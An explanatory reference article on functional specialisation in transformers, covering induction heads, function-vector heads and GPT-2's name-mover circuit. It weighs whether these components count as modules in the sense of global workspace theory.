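# Functional specialization of attention heads and MLP blocks in transformers

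## Transformer components, tests of function, and what workspace theories mean by a module

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It contains many attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and many MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. Training starts from random numbers and doesn't assign any part a function. Yet researchers who analyze trained models keep finding parts whose function can be described in one sentence, such as a head that copies an earlier word or a block that seems to supply a fact.

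Global workspace theory, a theory from cognitive science, explains consciousness by many specialised systems that work in parallel and share results through a common store of limited capacity. Whether attention heads and MLP blocks count as specialist modules in this sense depends on how strictly one defines a module and how good the evidence is that a given component does a given job.

### One token's path through the model

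A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, $d$ is 768. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents everything that happens next as a series of additions to this vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

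Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow the last token, "is". In each layer the attention heads act first, several side by side (GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each). A head has four learned matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at "is" into a query vector, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the stream at every position up to and including "is" into key vectors. The head scores each position by the dot product of query and key, and a softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

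$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at the current position, $x_j$ the stream at position $j$, and $d_h$ the internal width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small. If "France" receives a weight of 0.9, the head is attending mostly to "France". What it brings back depends on the other two matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses each $x_j$ to $d_h$ numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to the full width of the stream:

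$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices act only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Researchers therefore treat a head as two circuits, each of which needs its own explanation. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.

Once the heads have added their outputs, the MLP block reads the updated stream at "is" and at no other position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

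$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The numbers $n_u$ are the activations of the block's neurons (GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer), and $w_u$ is neuron $u$'s row of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron therefore adds one fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern.

Putting the layer together, with $l$ for the layer and $h$ for the head:

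$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{\,l}$$

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x^0 + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{head}^{\,l,h} + \sum_l \mathrm{MLP}^{\,l}\Big) W_U$$

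An analyst can therefore multiply each term by $W_U$ to see how much each head or block raised or lowered the logit for "Paris". Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. The analyst has to hold fixed the factor by which the model rescales the stream before each reading, even though that factor depends on everything in the stream. The method also misses indirect influence. A head in layer 3 may matter a great deal because a head in layer 9 uses its output to determine which positions to attend to, but the method attributes the effect to the head in layer 9.

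### What counts as evidence that a component does a job

The easiest evidence to collect is the attention pattern, the table of weights $a_{ij}$ on some text. One can guess the role of a head that always puts its weight on the previous token, for example. But the pattern shows only the QK half of the head. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and then it copies almost nothing from that token. Ferrando and colleagues report that, for such reasons, researchers came to regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does, and some now scale them by the size of the vectors the head moves.

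Stronger evidence comes from interfering with a component and measuring the effect on the model's output. The usual measure is the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two candidate next tokens. A single logit has no meaning by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit difference of 4 means that the model gives the first token about 55 times the probability of the second.

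Ablation replaces a component's output with another vector and records how the chosen metric changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of other prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one prompt drawn from such a set. Zero ablation is simple, but it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because some components add nearly the same vector whatever the input and later layers may rely on that constant. Ferrando and colleagues warn more generally that zeros and random noise can move the model away from its normal activations, in which case the results are weak evidence of how it normally works.

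Suppose that on the prompt "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a logit of 14 and "Rome" a logit of 10, a difference of 4. Direct attribution assigns 3 of those 4 points to head A. Over many prompts about different countries, A's average contribution to the Paris–Rome difference is 0, so mean ablation should reduce the difference on this prompt to 1, but the experimenter measures 2.5.

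The missing 1.5 points probably came from a later component, head B, whose output changed when A's was removed. This partial recovery is called self-repair. It makes a modest drop ambiguous, because a component that does most of a job in the intact model can look only half necessary when it is removed. The absence of a drop is ambiguous for the same reason. Early studies cited by Ferrando and colleagues found that removing a significant fraction of a model's heads did not necessarily hurt its performance. Those heads may have been idle, or others may have compensated for them.

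The 2.5 figure shows that A's output mattered for preferring Paris to Rome on this prompt, but A may not hold the fact itself. An earlier component may have looked up the capital, leaving A only to carry the answer to the last position. Finding out whether A also does other work requires a second task, such as measuring the model's preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject. If ablating A reduces that preference from 5.0 to 4.9, the damage is selective. If it falls to 3.0, either A was doing something more general or the ablation was too rough. Many published ablations report only the first kind of measurement, so they provide weaker evidence that a component is specialized.

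In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and replaces a component's output in one run with its output from the other. Resample ablation is a special case. In the example, the Italian prompt makes A contribute −3 instead of +3. Moving that output into the French run should take the difference from 4 to −2, enough to make the model answer "Rome", if the other components' outputs stay the same. Corrupting a good run in this way tests roughly whether the component's normal output is needed. The reverse patch puts A's French output into the Italian run to test whether that alone brings "Paris" back. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, when several components can each produce the same effect, restoring any one of them may be enough, although the model needs none of them in particular.

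Patching a component's whole output affects everything downstream, so ablating A mixed two effects. Path patching separates them by changing the output along only one route. If the final logits receive A's averaged output but head B receives the original, the difference falls from 4 to 1. If B receives the averaged output and the logits receive the original, the difference rises to 5.5. These changes of −3 and +1.5 add up to the −1.5 from the plain ablation. Researchers trace such routes to assemble a circuit, a set of components that together explain how the model performs one task.

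Finding a circuit requires human judgement. Ferrando and colleagues note that someone has to write the prompts and their altered counterparts, and that picking out the important part of the network takes inspection and knowledge of the task. A circuit therefore explains behaviour on a chosen family of prompts, and its components may not keep the same roles on other text.

Polysemanticity also complicates the choice of units of explanation. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might be active on both chemical formulas and legal Latin. Ferrando and colleagues explain that because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, features (human-interpretable properties of the input) have some tendency to line up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons are still common, however.

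The leading explanation for many of them is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. For example, three features can be stored in a plane as arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, reading along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so two dimensions have carried three features without error. When two features are active at once, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. Superposition works well if features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text can mention.

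A function may be distinct but distributed across many neurons, each of which also serves other functions. Ablating one neuron then slightly impairs several functions without removing any. Failure to find specialised components is therefore weaker evidence against specialised functions than it first appears.

### The modules of global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) state its thesis that localised processors act on perceptual contents, and that a content becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processors. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a co-author of that paper, has done the most to develop the theory since. In a lecture at the Collège de France (2026), he gave face recognition and spatial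 orientation as examples of Baars's processors. The processors run in parallel, but only one coalition of them at a time sends its output to the workspace. The workspace has a limited capacity and makes its contents available to all the other processors.

In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues proposed a neural version of the theory, in which the workspace is made up of neurons with long-range connections. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. Content enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity that suppresses competing content. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) cast some doubt on this part of the theory. It reported a general lack of ignition when a stimulus disappeared, and found only limited traces of some conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex. Both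 results concern the workspace. The idea of specialised processors around it is much older and less contested, and several rival theories share it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001) hold that unconscious processing relies on dedicated "modules", which can perform complex operations as well as simple ones. Reading a word and keeping one's balance are both complex, but they can run without attention once evolution, development or practice has established the pathways. Several unconscious operations can run at once if they don't make contradictory demands on the same modules. The workspace itself must draw on at least five categories of system: perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Dehaene and Naccache leave open whether each psychological module corresponds to a specific neural circuit. In transformers, too, functions do not map one-to-one onto neurons when those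 neurons are polysemantic.

Applying any of this to AI requires a criterion that does not mention brains. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws such criteria from several theories, on the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Four come from global workspace theory, in order of increasing strength. The first is "Multiple specialised systems capable of operating in parallel (modules)". The second requires a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck and a mechanism that selects what enters. The third requires that the contents of the workspace be available to all modules. The fourth requires that the selection depend on the state of the system, so that the workspace can be used to query modules one after another on a complex task.

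The first indicator is deliberately undemanding. Butlin and colleagues do not require modules to be closed off from information elsewhere in the system, or to use dedicated components with functions assigned before training. Requiring assigned functions would exclude heads and MLP blocks, which start training without any. Butlin and colleagues allow that more independent and differentiated modules may make a system a better candidate, but they read the theory as mainly about the process that integrates the modules, and less about the modules' exact character.

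The stricter conception they set aside comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which revived and defended a version of the old idea that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, among them a restricted subject matter, automatic operation, speed, a fixed neural architecture and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A module need not have all nine, but it should have most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information held elsewhere while it processes its input. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently pointed arrowheads look unequal even to a viewer who has measured them, because the viewer's knowledge does not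 reach the system that judges length.

Encapsulation is disputed even for human perception. Brushing a rubber hand in time with a person's hidden real hand can make the rubber one feel like their own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible single system that would draw on both sight and touch in this case. Some psychologists no longer require modules to be encapsulated. The review *Modularity in cognition* argues that critics of modularity miss the main reason evolutionary psychologists invoke it, which is functional specialization. In a transformer, encapsulation would be a matter of degree. The architecture lets a late head read what any earlier component wrote at the positions it can attend to, but the head's matrices pass only $d_h$ dimensions of the stream at a time, and training may have left it insensitive to most of the rest.

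Several definitions of a module fall between Fodor's and the one in the first indicator. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe modules as "relatively autonomous" systems that process information specific to particular tasks. Among the earlier definitions they compare, VanRullen and Kanai require independent modules, each with its own internal space of high-level representations. Juliani and colleagues require a set of modules that can change over time, arguing that what counts as a module in the brain depends on the activity of the moment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement that the set can change. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace connects to different modules at different times, and suppose that it is then permanently wired to all of them, with some connections idle. They find it implausible that adding the last connection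 would end the system's consciousness.

### Four questions for every case

The four questions below are this reference's own summary, and none of the works above presents them as a test. The wording of the first indicator supports only the first and fourth questions. The second and third come from stricter accounts of modules and from the remark by Butlin and colleagues that independence may strengthen a candidate. A component that fails those two could still satisfy the indicator, though as a weaker example.

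1. Is the component specialised? It should do one describable job, or handle one restricted kind of material. Good behaviour on the prompts that led to its discovery is a poor guide here, because a polysemantic component looks specialised on any narrow set of inputs. The evidence has to include ordinary text.

2. Is it separable, so that removing it takes away one job and spares others? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this functional dissociability and cites patients who lose the ability to recognise faces while the rest of their cognition stays normal. For a transformer the counterpart is an ablation with control tasks. Self-repair can hide a real loss, and a crude ablation can create a false one.

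3. Is it stable? *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* glosses Dehaene's modules as groups of networks that each serve a fixed, limited function, whereas Juliani and colleagues let membership shift from moment to moment. In a transformer one can look for stability across inputs, over the course of training, and between separately trained models. The first of these bears most directly on whether a given model has modules. The other two help to tell whether a specialisation is a regular product of training or an accident of one run.

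4. Does it work in parallel with others? In one sense every head passes, since all the heads in a layer compute at once from the same stream. But a head that needs the output of an earlier layer has to wait for it, and many of the best-understood circuits are chains of this kind. The more informative test follows from the proviso in Dehaene and Naccache: whether two components can do different jobs on the same input at the same time without spoiling each other's results.

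## Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that predicts repeated text. If the current token A occurred earlier and B came right after it, the head raises the score of B. For example, a name mentioned once in a document will probably come up again, and its first token then makes the rest easy to predict. Researchers have traced the mechanism down to the weights in small models, but they have had to revise their view of what the heads are for in larger ones.

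### How two heads complete a repeated string

Continuing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads in different layers. In the input "cat plum desk rope plum", for example, a repeat would continue with "desk". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends almost entirely to the token just before the current one, and its OV circuit copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. At "desk", it adds a vector that represents "preceded by plum".

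The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "plum" its query encodes the current token, but its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches any position whose predecessor was "plum". With invented scores, the attention comes out like this:

| Position | Token | Predecessor in the key | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
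| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | plum | cat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | desk | plum | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | rope | desk | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | plum | rope | 0 | 0.007 |

The OV circuit then copies the token at the attended position. If full attention to a token adds 4 to that token's logit, "desk" gains 3.9, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 49. If the keys had encoded each position's own token, the query would have matched the two "plum"s and the head would have predicted "plum" again.

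Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a string of random tokens that occurs twice. Random tokens rule out any help from knowing which words usually go together. The head must show prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It must also copy, which means raising the logit of whatever token it attends to. For a random string of $s$ tokens and its repeat, the usual prefix-matching score is the average weight on the correct position:

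$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Researchers can also check copying from the weights alone, by multiplying the head's OV matrices by the embedding matrix $W_E$ (which turns tokens into vectors) on one side and the unembedding on the other:

$$M = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

Each entry of $M$ gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. A copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a mixture of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mixture promotes the same mixture. With a vocabulary of just "desk" and "rope", compare

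$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$M_1$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and it copies. $M_2$ has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and it promotes "rope" when the head attends to "desk" and vice versa. The eigenvalue test is only a summary, since a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of a particular token.

Olsson and colleagues treat induction heads as a subset of the many attention heads that copy. Induction heads differ from other copying heads in their QK circuit.

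GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing the same job, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head at the second "plum" attends to the first "plum" and copies its position, 2, into the current token's residual stream. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one and matches position 3, where "desk" is. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, and many models do not. The term "induction head" therefore refers to a function that at least two different circuits can carry out.

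### The early-training phase change

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss (the model's prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

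Their evidence came from snapshots of 34 models taken during training. In-context learning improved abruptly in every model with more than one layer. In the full-scale models, this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens in the text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, in geometric mean. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models did not develop these heads, and their in-context learning did not improve abruptly.

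That is only a coincidence in time, so they also changed the architecture to let each head blend a position's key with the previous position's key. This provides the information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did go through the jump, and deeper ones went through it earlier than usual.

The ablations were the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP blocks, the heads clearly mattered, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that they accounted for most in-context learning only suggestive. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 training snapshots of each. For those models, they relied on timing and on similarities to the small models. They also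 raised a serious alternative explanation, that the jump in in-context learning marks the point when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and that induction heads are only one of several results of that change.

### Why the heads appear suddenly, and why there are several

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the jump in a setting simple enough to analyze in detail. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP blocks on sequences of images and labels. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new instance of one of the characters. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label. Accuracy stalled at 50%, because the model had learned only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence,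 and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

Researchers studied how induction heads form by clamping parts of the circuit, which means holding chosen activations at ideal values throughout training so that the network has to learn only the rest. They identified three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the induction head's query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. When the network had only the label copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

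A toy model explains the stall. Reduced to single numbers, it has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, with one number for each subcircuit, and training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9. Each subcircuit therefore learns slowly until the others work, and then all three speed up together. The decomposition also explained how the data shifted the jump. More kinds of character delayed the matching subcircuit, and more labels delayed the copying one.

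The trained network had eight heads in its second layer, and several of them became induction heads. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues also switched off every second-layer head but one. With only Head 3 active, the network reached about 98% accuracy, roughly the same as with the other seven heads and no Head 3. The heads add to the same answer, and each can compensate for the loss of others. The three previous-token heads in the first layer were redundant in the same way, and they were not paired one-to-one with the induction heads. A network with only one working second-layer head throughout training still learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

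### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning must involve more than copying. Given "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. To do this, it has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call few-shot learning.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to a set of heads that carry a representation of the task. Researchers find these heads by recording each head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples to hide the task, replace the head's output with the recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Adding together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task even when the examples don't show it.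 In GPT-J, an open language model, the most effective heads attended to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, of these heads also behaved as induction heads on random strings.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated, and in most models the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

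This correlation affected the results of ablation experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

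The result flipped on the older measure, which is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the conflict with the 2022 paper therefore arises because "in-context learning" refers to two different quantities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) found the same split in three models of around 3 billion parameters. The evidence now looks fairly solid that induction heads help most with predicting later text and function-vector heads with few-shot tasks.

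The two kinds of head are also linked during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from training, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. Induction may be a step towards a better mechanism, which replaces it once the head has learned it. Or these heads may be polysemantic, so that their induction scores drop only because they now perform several functions. Yin and Steinhardt regard the importance of function-vector heads with low induction scores as evidence against the second conjecture. The first is weakened by the fact that some function-vector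 heads never had high induction scores.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by training two models with a billion parameters each. In one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the data, which removed most of the training signal for copying. This model's accuracy at continuing repeated random strings ended up 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Early in training, at step 5,000, it scored 13.3%, against 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens were skipped. Only one of the 128 heads in the model trained without the predictable tokens ever passed a prefix-matching score of 80%, against 12 in the ordinary model.

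The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples, averaging 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks that could not be solved by copying, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. In tasks with few possible answers, however, the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The altered model also developed function-vector heads. The sudden appearance of many induction heads is therefore not necessary for few-shot learning. Few-shot learning may still depend on induction heads to a lesser degree, because some prefix matching remained, and accuracy was low enough in both models that results could differ on harder tasks.

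A still smaller model can learn to infer tasks where copying is of no use at all. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, gave a two-layer attention model with a small classifier on top four item–label pairs and a new item to label. Three different tasks assigned labels to the items in three different ways, and the new item never appeared among the examples. Accuracy rose in three jumps, with a different circuit behind each:

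- At 30–40%, both layers attended only to the new item. The model knew the item's possible labels but could do little more than guess which task was in force.
- At about 75%, the first layer attended to the labels in the examples and ignored which items they belonged to. This helps by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks and no repeated labels, a candidate label that already belongs to another item cannot be the answer.
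- At 100%, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer read the joined pairs.

With several heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy merged into a smoother curve because different heads formed different circuits in parallel. The circuits still changed abruptly, so a smooth learning curve in a large model is poor evidence that its circuits develop gradually.

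### Copying tokens and copying words

Even plain copying divides into two functions in larger models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word. To find concept induction heads, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They ran a model on a prompt where the word had appeared before, and patched one head's output into a run where it had not, at the position just before the word. If the patch makes the second token, "ax", more likely one step later, the head probably carried the word as a unit. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the very next one. The two rankings of heads had little overlap in any of the four models, each of about 7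 or 8 billion parameters. The attention patterns were also consistent with the distinction, since token heads attended to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word.

The ablations used lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that the model had to complete. In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but left nonsense copying intact. Removing the top token heads severely impaired nonsense copying but not translation. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either type of head can do it. Two other models showed similar results, while in Pythia-6.9b the effect of removing token heads was less clear. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7b to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form.

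### Induction heads as candidate modules

Induction heads specialise in an operation rather than a subject matter, whereas the face-recognition processor in Dehaene's example specialises in faces. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that meet the strict definition on random strings but also match more abstract patterns. One attends to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another was tested on invented lists where each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. It seems simpler to describe these heads as doing one job than several, with each head finding the analogous earlier place and bringing forward what came next, using representations that earlier layers have made more or less abstract. Function-vector heads fit that description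 less well, so heads that score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures are harder to describe this way.

Separability depends on the size of the unit. Feucht and colleagues showed it in both directions, but only for sets of heads. Single heads are often redundant, and even a large effect from one head doesn't show that it does the job alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head in small open models and found that removing the MLP block in the same layer hurt copying about as much or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. Zeroing a whole block is a crude intervention, so this is weak evidence that MLP blocks copy, but it counts against treating the head as a self-contained unit.

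Induction heads form early in training in nearly every ordinary transformer with two or more layers that researchers have checked, though some of these heads later become function-vector heads. How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a grown model, which started with four layers and added more by duplicating them, and a looped model, which ran a block of its layers twice. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, even for few-shot tasks. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. The copies remained induction heads even though they trained separately afterwards.

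Induction heads depend on the output of a previous-token head, and GPT-2 small in turn uses induction heads in its circuit for completing names. But different kinds of head can also contribute to the same prediction in parallel without disrupting each other. Feucht and colleagues patched head outputs between translation prompts with different words and languages, and found that concept heads supplied the word's meaning while function-vector heads supplied the output language. When they moved the concept heads' output from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they moved the function-vector heads' output from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German prompt's word but produced it in English.

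## Name-mover heads and the heads that back them up

GPT-2 small uses four of its induction heads in a larger circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model chooses between the two names and assigned functions to 26 attention heads. The circuit has since become the standard case for studying self-repair, because removing its most important heads barely changed the result.

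### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

They found the circuit by path patching. Each sentence had a counterpart with three different, unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they ran the model on the original sentence but took that head's output from the counterpart. They held every other head at its original output, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP blocks. After finding the heads with the largest direct effects, they repeated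 the procedure with those heads as the destination, and kept working back towards the start of the model.

The heads that raised the logit difference most at the final "to" were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) These name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of many names through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' scores.

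The name movers need something to steer them away from "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend from "to" to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that "John" receives less attention. They pass on both the name to avoid and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both pointed to the wrong name, and the results fitted a simple sum:

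$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 when the position is correct and −1 when it is the other name's position. $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. When both are inverted, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured value of −3.16. The model then favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary" before.

The position comes from heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first "John", which they find using previous-token heads. On repeated text an induction head would promote "went", but in this circuit its output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Patching in altered positions at this stage lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching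 in different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head produces the pointer.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the repetition and its position |
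| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | marks the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | names | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies by head | contributes more when the name movers are missing |

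Some of these entries simplify the heads' behavior. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have diffuse attention patterns, and later work found finer structure inside name movers 9.9 and 10.0. The circuit also works in stages. The S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier detection of the repeated name, and the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Only heads at the same stage work in parallel.

### How much the circuit explains

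Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. To test faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit and compared the resulting logit difference with the whole model's. It was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the original. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that used the same template with random names. This preserves whatever makes a name likely at that point in the sentence. The 87% therefore covers only the choice between "Mary" and "John", not the model's grasp of the sentence.

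A circuit can easily pass the faithfulness test with parts missing. A smaller circuit without any backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. The completeness test is harder because it removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and requires the two to stay similar. They stayed similar when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and have no clear interpretation. The model evidently has ways of finding the name that are missing from the circuit.

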